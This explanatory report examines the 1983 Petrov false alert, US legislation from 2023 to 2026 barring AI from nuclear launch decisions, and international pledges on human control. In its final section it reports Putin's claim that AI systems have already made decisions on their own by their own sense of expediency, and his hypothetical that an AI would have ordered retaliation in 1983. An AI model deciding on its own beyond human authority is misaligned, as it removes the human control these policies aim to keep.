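# The 1983 Soviet False Alert in the Case for Human Control of Nuclear Weapons

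## The September 1983 false alert and the record behind it

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. The report was false, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors so. The Soviet Union kept the episode secret, and it became public only in the early 1990s. Since then journalists, film-makers and campaigners have called Petrov the man who saved the world. People who want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons often cite that night as a case in which a person caught a computer's error.

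The command centre belonged to the Soviet early warning system, the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect and assess a missile attack. That night it produced a false alert, a warning of an attack that is not happening. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which staff judge a real attack false or no sensor picks it up. Early warning is one part of nuclear command and control (often abbreviated NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and communications through which a state decides on nuclear use, orders it and carries it out. How dangerous the 1983 alert was depends mostly on how the rest of Soviet command and control would have responded to it.

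### The night at Serpukhov-15

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which gave the leadership up to 15 minutes to respond. Satellites that detected the launch itself could extend that to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The satellites, named Oko ("eye"), carried infrared sensors to detect the hot gases of a rising missile. They sent their data to Serpukhov-15, the bunker where Petrov was on shift.

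The Soviet military formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, nine months before the alert. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives that date in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the fullest assessment of the episode. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence troops, later admitted that the system's performance at the time left much to be desired. His recollections appear with those of other officers in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Pozdeev, 2019), a Russian volume for the centenary of his birth. The sensors had to distinguish a launch from the lights of American cities and the afterburners of thousands of jets taking off each day.

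Petrov knew the system's weaknesses better than most duty officers would have. He was deputy head of the department that worked on its software, and he regularly took 12-hour shifts in the bunker to stay familiar with it, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

Petrov described the alert in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the report as "highest". About a minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Operators could also look directly at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no launch. Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When no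 warhead had landed after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. The strongest was the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American first strike, since an attack with only five would leave nearly the whole Soviet arsenal able to retaliate. A real attack was therefore unlikely to produce a report of five missiles. A fault in the warning system, which had only just entered service and had produced false alarms before, was much more likely to do so. A stranger reason was that the alert had passed all of the computer's 28 or 29 checks, which Petrov found hard to believe.

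In a 2015 Associated Press interview, carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), Petrov also pointed to the ground radars, which he recalled could not confirm a launch. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, because the radar screens would have been empty then in a real attack too. A missile from Montana takes about half an hour to arrive, and by Forden and colleagues' figures the radars would have seen it only in the second half of its flight. Petrov had about 10 minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters.

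In interviews with both the BBC and the Associated Press, Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about starting a third world war, though his character does so in a film about that night. He had to decide how reliable the computer was.

The usual explanation for the false alert, sunlight reflected from clouds, comes largely from Forden and colleagues. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. At the moment of the alarm, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were in line. High clouds over Malmstrom could then have reflected concentrated sunlight into the sensors, with little air above them to weaken it.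 Reflections from several clouds in turn would have looked like successive launches. Forden and colleagues called this a guess, but found some support for it in the Soviet decision, apparently taken the next year, to add a satellite that viewed the same fields from a very different angle.

The Soviet recollections broadly agree with this explanation but differ in detail. Votintsev blamed a combat program that its designers had not finished adapting to high solar activity. Major General Yevgeny Gavrilin, who took part in the official inquiry, blamed the moment when the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night, and compared the effect to driving out of a dark tunnel into daylight. All of them blame a combination of light and software. Gavrilin's description of the inquiry gives reason not to expect a more precise explanation. The fault had happened in space, and the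 investigators had only some telemetry to work from. The military wanted to blame the equipment, and the designers wanted to blame the crew. Gavrilin, who represented the office that had ordered the system, argued with Votintsev for three days and nights before they signed a report.

### From a warning to a launch order

Petrov had no power to launch anything. According to Podvig, Serpukhov-15 passed its information to the command post of the early-warning army. That post added its own assessment and forwarded both to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which were a separate service at the time. The main command centre would then warn the command centre of the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start the launch procedure.

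If the General Staff had accepted the warning, its duty officer would have opened a conference call on a dedicated secure network. Podvig believes that the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to execute a launch order. The preliminary command removed that block by opening the channels through which an order could travel, but it did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then have waited for positive confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only after that could the leadership have ordered a launch, and it could also have decided against one. Podvig cites a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who took part in Soviet strategic planning, for the view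 that the leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not responded.

The Soviet Union had a backup in case an attack killed the leadership. Once the preliminary command had gone out, a reserve command post could order a launch by itself, but only if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Soviet planners discussed an automatic version, known in the West as the Dead Hand. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support among top leaders, and the system never ran automatically.

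"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act before a system can proceed. By that definition, the Soviet procedure had humans in the loop at every step that mattered for a launch, beginning with the preliminary command. But if the alarm travelled up the chain automatically, as Podvig thinks it did, the system could pass it on without Petrov's approval. In that case, he could tell his superiors that the computer was wrong, as he did, but could not stop its message from reaching them.

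All of this assumes that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, that is, to fire back on a warning before any enemy warhead had landed. Popular accounts usually assume that it did. The BBC article describes a protocol of retaliation and calls a retaliatory strike "almost certain" in the climate of 1983. Podvig argues that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack and striking back with whatever survived. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. Geography was also an obstacle, because the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward. Satellites could supply a second, independent sign of an attack, but leaders who insisted on both signs would still have had to wait for the radars, so the satellites gained them no time. In the early 1980s the military began to prepare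 for launching while an attack was still under way, but even then the plan was to wait for the first explosions.

Podvig's case is strong, but he did not always hold this view. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) described early warning satellites as vital to a launch-on-warning capability, and called that capability "an important building block" of deterrence for both countries. His later position draws on evidence that appeared afterwards, above all the Khromov interview and a 2003 book on command and control by Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig also grants that a true launch on warning was technically possible.

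Two other Soviet officers describe the procedure a little differently. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from the radars. Radars detect warheads in flight, so a launch at that point would still have been a launch on warning, but a satellite fault alone could not have caused it. Ivan Yesin, who worked at missile forces headquarters in 1983, was interviewed for Flashback Television's documentary *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*. He imagined General Secretary Yuri Andropov learning of an American launch and reaching for the briefcase from which he could authorise nuclear use, with three or four minutes to decide. This is closer to the popular picture, but Yesin made clear that he was speculating, and he was discussing a strike by American missiles based in Europe, which could have reached Moscow in under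 ten minutes. He also expected that Soviet missiles would survive to strike back in any case, though less effectively.

### Who says so

Most of the well-known details come from Petrov himself. David Hoffman's 1999 report in The Washington Post brought his story to American readers, and later retellings such as Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) and Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) repeat its account. Hoffman interviewed Petrov again in 2006 for his book *The Dead Hand*, which is the main source for Russia Matters and for Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Podvig also relies on the book for Petrov's reasoning. Agreement among these English-language accounts is therefore not independent confirmation. Petrov gave other interviews, including one that the King's College London archive lists as a 2007 transcript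 (King's Collections' *Interview with Stanislav Petrov*, 2007). He gave all of these interviews fifteen years or more after the event.

Petrov is the only source for the siren and the words on the screen, the near-panic in the room, the "funny feeling" in his gut, the 50-50 odds, and his reasons for doubting the alert. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him. His story stayed broadly stable, he played down his own part ("Nonsense!" he told TIME when a reporter brought up his heroism), and the Soviet commanders confirm that Oko reported a launch that had not happened, that Petrov was on duty, and that he judged the report false. Nobody can check his belief that any other officer on shift would have raised the alarm. He told the BBC that he was the only one in his team with a civilian education and that the others had learned to obey orders, but Podvig thinks that mistrust of the new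 system was common among its operators.

The commanders contradict each other on many other points. Votintsev, whose 1993 articles helped bring the episode to light, dated it to July 1983 and described a report of a mass launch. Major General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit, dated it to the night of 25 to 26 September and described launches of single missiles. Votintsev and Gavrilin name different men as head of the inquiry. The alert almost certainly happened in September, since Sobinov's and Petrov's accounts and the position of the Sun in Forden and colleagues' reconstruction all support that date.

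Whether Petrov broke the rules is also disputed. The BBC article describes his decision as a "dereliction of duty". Sobinov told Votintsev that same night that Petrov and the crew had acted correctly and followed their instructions, and he recalls that Votintsev had no complaint. Petrov did receive a reprimand, by his account for errors in the logbook, and he believed that the investigators had wanted a scapegoat. Sobinov had reasons to defend the crew, since he had just taken command of it, and he resented Petrov's fame, which he dismissed as "political speculation" by the West to play up a Russian threat. But he was in a better position than a news outlet to know what the instructions required, although neither side quotes them.

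The most important disagreement is over how far the false warning travelled. Votintsev wrote that Petrov did not let it out of the bunker. Gavrilin said that the system contained it, so it never reached the country's main command posts. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list of incidents on the GlobalSecurity website, it reached the warning system's command post and went no further. Sobinov also says it reached that post. In the version that Daily Kos reproduces, an automatic alert went to General Staff headquarters before Petrov could decide anything. Forden and colleagues thought this possible, because Petrov remembered headquarters calling him for more information. Podvig thinks it likely, and adds that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

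Sobinov's testimony is enough to set aside Votintsev's claim that nothing left the bunker. Sobinov was on the scene within hours and had no motive to exaggerate how far the warning spread. Whether it went on to the General Staff is less certain. The answer affects how we understand Petrov's role, though he was not the last barrier before a launch in either case. If the warning stopped at the next command post, the men who could have authorised a launch never saw it. If it went all the way up, they saw it and did not act, and Petrov's telephone call was one piece of advice among several.

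### How close the alert came

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, told Dateline NBC in 2000 that the false alert was "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Bright Star Sound quotes the remark on a page honouring Petrov. Podvig thinks the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated", and told Korducki more bluntly, "Nobody would've pressed the button."

The argument for Blair's view rests mostly on the political climate. Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in a 1981 speech that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). By the autumn of 1983 he was General Secretary, and some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before the alert, killing 269 people. Leaders who feared a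 first strike might have interpreted an ambiguous warning as an attack.

The tension could also work in the other direction. Petrov knew of it and still thought an attack out of nowhere unlikely, and Podvig argues that Soviet officers in general expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. They also knew that the warning system was unreliable. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches, and an alert of five missiles was much closer to an individual launch than to a massive attack.

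Podvig's account is more convincing than Blair's, which requires Soviet leaders to have been willing to launch on a warning from one new satellite system. The procedure Podvig describes gave them no reason to do so. Still, his conclusion deserves less confidence than he gives it. By his own account, documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent", so his finding of "no evidence" that the General Staff considered acting on the alert comes from a record in which such evidence would be hard to find. The worst outcome he allows for is a preliminary command, which would not have fired a missile but would have made a launch order possible and given the reserve command post its conditional authority. That command would have been a response to a false alarm caused by sunlight, at a time when some of the men on the conference call thought an American attack might be coming.

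## The 2023 US bill against AI-initiated nuclear launch

The safeguards in the Soviet launch procedure were military rules, which the leadership could have changed. The American rule that a person must decide on nuclear use is also a policy, and a later administration could drop it. On 26 April 2023, four members of Congress introduced a bill to make the rule law, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (MeriTalk, 2023). The sponsors were Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican. In their press release, reprinted by the local news site Framingham Source, they said they wanted to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions.

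The bill does not mention the 1983 alert or any other false alert, so anyone who cites Petrov in support of it is adding an argument that is not in the text. The sponsors based their case on the law of war and on commitments the US government had already made.

### The findings

The Senate version of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* is five pages long. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders joined Markey in sponsoring it. It opens with nine findings, which are the sponsors' factual and legal reasons for the bill.

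Several of the findings concern the law of war. The sponsors quote a prohibition on indiscriminate weapons from the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which forbids harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" an attacker expects. Since the treaty deals with conventional weapons, the sponsors seem to have used it as a statement of principle rather than as a rule that already bound nuclear forces. They also quote the Pentagon's Law of War Manual on commanders' duty to reduce the risk to civilians. The last finding, for which they cite no authority, is that human control, human legal judgement and compliance with humanitarian law are essential in nuclear command and control.

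Only one finding gives a reason why a machine in particular should not make the decision. It comes from a December 2021 report in which Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School argued that robots lack the "compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment" needed to treat people humanely.

Another three findings describe existing policy. The sponsors quote the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and the State Department's Political Declaration of February 2023, which both call for human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. They also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had recommended that the United States publicly affirm its policy that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The remaining findings give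 the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system and list the effects of a large nuclear war, including firestorms, fallout and failed harvests.

In 1983 a machine misread its sensors, and Petrov had to decide whether to trust the computer. None of the nine findings concerns that kind of error, and the Human Rights Watch passage is about mercy. Petrov's story supports a different argument for human control, that a person can catch an error the machine cannot.

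### The ban and its definitions

After its findings, the bill includes a "sense of Congress", a formal but nonbinding statement of opinion. It says that lethal autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot properly comply with international humanitarian law, and that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The bill's binding provision would have barred the government from spending federal money, in any fiscal year, on using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. Because the ban applied to money spent on using such a system, it would apparently not have stopped research or construction.

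The ban's reach depended partly on how the bill defined an autonomous weapons system. The sponsors took their wording from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The bill's findings quote the directive's 2012 edition, although the Pentagon had issued a new one in January 2023. The ban itself would have used the edition in force on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting the directive.

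Meaningful human control means human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. This is stricter than the usual idea of a human in the loop, which someone could satisfy by pressing a button when a computer prompted them for approval.

The two definitions are hard to reconcile. A system that selects and engages targets without further human intervention seems, almost by definition, to lack human control over selection and engagement. On that reading, the words "not subject to meaningful human control" exempt no autonomous system. A looser reading would count the choices people make before they switch the system on, so a commander who had fixed the targets, time, place and manner in advance would be in control even if the machine did everything afterwards. The sponsors did not specify which reading they meant.

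The ban might also not cover a system that fires only at targets people have already chosen. Such a system does not obviously "select" anything, so it might not count as an autonomous weapons system. The automatic version of the Dead Hand that Soviet planners discussed could have fallen outside the ban for this reason, even though a computer would have chosen the moment of launch.

The operative clause does not mention artificial intelligence. It would have covered any autonomous system, however simple its software, but not an advanced AI that only advised the people who decide. The ban would have applied only to launching and targeting, while the policy statements in the findings also cover actions that inform a nuclear decision, which could include the work of an early warning system.

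### How the bill failed

"We need to ensure that humans hold the power alone" over nuclear weapons, "not robots", Markey said in the press release. MeriTalk carried the remark, as did Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023). Like the findings, his argument does not depend on any past failure of a warning system.

The House version attracted 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's page on the bill (2023). It went to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees the day it was introduced, and died there. Fox News reported that Markey also drew on the bill for an amendment later in 2023, part of a package that his office said would advance disarmament and move money from nuclear weapons to vaccine research. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, labels its copy of the bill (2023) "now defunct".

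### Section 1638

Part of the idea became law in December 2024 in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual act in which Congress sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*, the House passed the act by 281 to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and President Joe Biden signed it on 23 December. Those votes were on the whole act, so they are weak evidence of support for its short provision on AI.

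The provision is Section 1638, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces. It establishes as US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways AI might do so. It might affect how weapons systems function, weaken the validation of communications from command authorities (the checks that an order is genuine), or erode "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

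Section 1638 is much weaker than the 2023 bill. Congress wrote "should not" where Markey and his colleagues had proposed to cut off funding. The section does not define human control or ban AI in nuclear targeting. Its phrase about positive human actions requires people to carry out the President's decision, but does not cover the information on which the President bases that decision.

Congress was optimistic about AI in that earlier stage. In the same section, it stated that AI offers opportunities to "strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks", but warned that the tools must not expose strategic assets to compromise. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes the policy as allowing AI "to be integrated in early warning capabilities".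 That goes a little further than the statute, because strengthening the *security* of a network could mean protecting it from hackers rather than judging whether a satellite has seen a missile. But the section does not forbid using AI for that judgement, so Encode fairly describes what the law permits.

Encode named Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as the provision's champions in Congress. Encode's vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, said that before the act there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". Encode described the policy as keeping final authorisation for nuclear use "firmly under human control". The statute sets out this principle but gives no court or agency a way to enforce it. Neither Encode's announcement nor the 2023 bill mentions 1983.

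### The letter of September 2026

Lieu and Markey have since treated Section 1638 as the American position that other countries should match. On 15 September 2026 they wrote to President Donald Trump, who was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping the following week. They asked him to obtain a commitment from Xi that AI would not weaken China's nuclear safeguards or remove people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026), a news agency report, quotes the letter at length.

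Lieu and Markey argued for reciprocity, writing that the United States already follows the principle and "so should the PRC". They did not accuse China of having let AI launch weapons, and they gave no details of how its launch systems work. In the quoted passages, they do not mention 1983, and they come closest to describing a false alert when they warn that AI might "accidentally or intentionally" cause a nuclear disaster.

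The letter describes US law in stronger terms than the statute uses. Lieu and Markey wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" is a reasonable paraphrase of the statute's "positive human actions", but "requires" is harder to defend because Section 1638 is a statement of policy. If Xi had agreed to the same words, China would have accepted a principle that Congress had given no means of enforcement.

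### The bans proposed in 2026

Several senators evidently thought the existing law was not enough. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would forbid the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Secretary of Defense could grant waivers of up to a year from the bill's restrictions on autonomous weapons, but not from the nuclear ban.

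In the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), Senator Slotkin's office argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". It says the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain with the President as commander in chief because they can cause mass destruction. This is a firmer basis for a permanent ban than the 1983 episode could provide, because it would still hold if computers became so reliable that their mistakes were no longer a reason to keep people in charge.

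In June Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. It would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets and from executing a launch, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). It would also require written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the department deployed "high-consequence" AI, which includes systems for nuclear command and control. Early warning is part of nuclear command and control, so this rule could cover AI that assesses an apparent attack, but it would require a review of such systems, not prohibit them. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI, and gave nuclear command and control as an example.

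A third proposal advanced furthest. Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Armed Services Committee and the defence spending subcommittee respectively, introduced it as a bill on 8 June. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted most of its language into the draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the result as a categorical ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and traces the aim to the 2023 bill. Slotkin had told reporters the week before that she expected her own limits in the draft, and that inclusion in the base text "means there's [bipartisan] agreement" (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

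The difference between decision and execution could matter. The committee's wording might allow a President who had decided to launch to leave the remaining steps to an AI, since the AI would not have made the decision. Slotkin's might allow an AI to recommend a launch so forcefully that the human decision became a formality, as long as people carried out the order. Neither text bans AI from choosing nuclear targets. The 2023 bill would have banned this for autonomous systems without meaningful human control, and Gillibrand proposed banning it outright.

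The committee also wants the Pentagon to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Few such records existed after the 1983 alert. Whether the repository would cover early warning systems depends on the final text.

The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Slotkin, Gillibrand and Warren voted against it, as did Mark Kelly, who had written another of the year's military AI bills. Their votes are poor evidence of their views on the AI provisions, because the draft also authorised two new types of theatre-range nuclear weapon and a defence budget of $1.15 trillion. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). As of November 2026, Congress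 had not enacted a final version, and Section 1638 remained the law.

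## Government statements on human control of nuclear use, 2022 to 2026

The bills in Congress would write into law a promise that the US government had already made as policy. Between 2022 and 2026 several nuclear-armed states made similar promises, on their own or together. None of these promises is legally binding or mentions the 1983 alert, and their wording differs in important ways. Russia's president was the most prominent official to cite the alert, though Russia had not joined any of the promises.

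### "Informing and executing"

Most of the texts share wording from a working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in July 2022 for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states have given up the right to nuclear weapons. The three governments said that, in line with long-standing policy, they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions ...". Russia blocked the conference's final document that August, but the promise still stood as a political statement by the three governments because a working paper doesn't need other states' agreement.

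In June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. The promise keeps political leaders in charge but does not specify how the systems below them would work.

In the October 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

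The two American promises differ slightly. The three governments promised human "control and involvement", which is more than keeping a person "in the loop", but the Review explicitly covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. That decision might be harder to carry out than the decision to start if the command system were damaged.

Both texts depend on the word "critical", but neither defines it. If software filters the satellite data and an officer reviews the result, a government could say it had kept its promise, even if the officer had no practical way to check what the software had discarded.

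In another passage of the Posture Review, which does not concern AI, the administration said that the United States could launch its forces while under nuclear attack but did not rely on doing so, because enough of them would survive a first strike. A president who does not need to fire quickly has more time to let people check whether a warning is false.

In The Hague in February 2023, the State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It carried over the three-power wording but changed the promise into advice that states "should" maintain human control and involvement, and it presented the whole declaration as non-binding guidelines. The sponsors of the 2023 House and Senate bill cited this version that April.

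In November 2023 the State Department published a revised declaration without the nuclear sentence. Dozens of governments have endorsed the revised version, so their support is not evidence that they accept the nuclear commitment. The sentence reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, but China attended the summit and did not endorse it.

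### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had made a clear commitment to leave nuclear decisions to people. He said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's account of the meeting included the same point about nuclear weapons. The leaders signed nothing and did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

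The Lima wording covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, while the three-power paper also covers "informing and executing" that decision. Under the Lima wording, either country could let AI judge whether an attack was under way, as long as a person then chose how to respond.

That gap matters particularly for China. It has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so if it keeps that pledge, its leaders would consider using them only after concluding that someone else had done so or was doing so. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building early warning satellites and radars and moving towards a posture that would let it fire back before enemy warheads land. Its leaders could then be in full control of the decision to launch and still depend entirely on a machine's assessment that an attack was under way.

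In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, argued that AI could improve the information reaching decision-makers but insisted that it must never make the decisions for them. That position is consistent with the Lima wording, but it is consistent with the Posture Review only if people remain involved in the critical parts of gathering and assessing the information.

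### The United Nations and the review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has taken a position close to the Lima one. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, any decision on their use must rest with humans, not machines.

The General Assembly went further that December, when it adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of these systems as a whole, including the parts that produce warnings. More than 110 states voted for it. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had been promising human control in its own documents for three years. A state can oppose a resolution while agreeing with some of its ideas, and nuclear-armed states often resist texts in which other states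 tell them how to run their arsenals. Even so, the vote shows how far the American promise was a national policy that Washington did not want other states to write. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

Russia had been a more consistent opponent. In December 2024, it and North Korea cast the only votes against a milder UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.

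The next Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, in spring 2026, ended without consensus, as the previous two had. The treaty's members therefore had no agreed final document in which to adopt a common standard on AI and nuclear weapons, and the three-power paper of 2022 remains a statement by only three governments.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Lieu and Markey had asked Trump to get a nuclear commitment from Xi. Two months later, he brought back a result that covered a broader subject in vaguer terms.

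Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On 20 November, after returning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Bessent counted this among the major achievements of the trip. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "SI", the administration's term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent added that this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over the technology.

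A nuclear launch is clearly a major military action, so the understanding, as Bessent described it, would rule out a launch by an AI acting alone. It would also cover large conventional attacks, which the Lima statement did not. But Bessent's standard is lower, because the Lima statement requires human control of the nuclear decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved" in military decisions "that SI makes". Taken literally, this means that the AI makes the decision and a person takes some part in it. The exact wording of a television interview may not mean much, but the interview is the evidence for the understanding. In it, Bessent, a finance minister, was summarising a conversation between two other people and giving one government's version of it.

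He also did not say whether the Shenzhen understanding replaces the Lima statement or adds to it, though nothing he said withdraws the earlier commitment. If the understanding adds to the statement, China has now accepted human control of nuclear use and human involvement in other major operations. If officials come to treat the Shenzhen wording as the one that applies, the standard for nuclear use will have weakened from human control to human involvement.

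### Putin's use of the 1983 alert

On 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin retold the Petrov story to make an argument about AI at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual gathering in Moscow of policy experts from Russia and abroad.

*Putin: The World Still Has to Learn to Coexist with AI* (Sputnik's Chinese-language service, 2026) quotes Putin describing a present danger, saying that people had already recorded cases in which AI made decisions by itself, according to its own idea of what was expedient. He said this concerned both civilian and military matters, and that algorithms would carry more responsibility as the technology spread. He did not think anyone could stop technical progress, but thought people had to understand its consequences, above all in military use, according to *Putin Warned of the Danger of Digital Totalitarianism* (Zamakhina, 2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya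 Gazeta.

According to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), *Putin Recalled the Feat of the Missile Officer Petrov*, Putin then conceded that no human can match a machine's ability to analyse information almost instantly. But he said people have instinct, intuition and the ability to make decisions that are not obvious, which sometimes turn out to be the only right ones and occasionally save lives.

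Putin called the Petrov case "a very persuasive example". He said "any algorithm" would have classified the report of five American missiles as an unambiguous reason to strike back, but Petrov, an experienced officer, doubted the signal. With an AI in his place, Putin said, "everything could have turned out quite differently".

The facts in Putin's account are accurate but incomplete, and his inference is less well supported. He moved from what any algorithm *would* have done to what *could* have happened, and offered no evidence for the stronger claim. He also credited Petrov's doubt to instinct and experience, although Petrov's best reason, the small number of missiles, is one that a programmer could write as a rule. In the passage that RIA Novosti quotes, Putin left out everyone above Petrov in the chain of command, so a listener could easily conclude that Petrov's judgement alone prevented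 a launch.

State television simplified the story further. Vesti (2026), in *Putin, Speaking of AI in the Army, Recalled the Feat of the Soviet Missile Officer Petrov*, summarised Putin as saying that no artificial intelligence could have spotted the error. It also reported that Petrov did not start the procedure for a retaliatory strike, though he had no authority to do so.

Putin's term for the strike, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, means launch on warning, which by Podvig's account was not the Soviet plan in 1983. But Putin had used the same term at the same forum in October 2018 to describe current Russian policy, under which Russia would fire once its warning system confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. The nuclear doctrine he signed in November 2024 lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use, and leaves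 the decision to the president. His story may therefore describe the risks of present-day Russian policy better than it describes the Soviet procedure.

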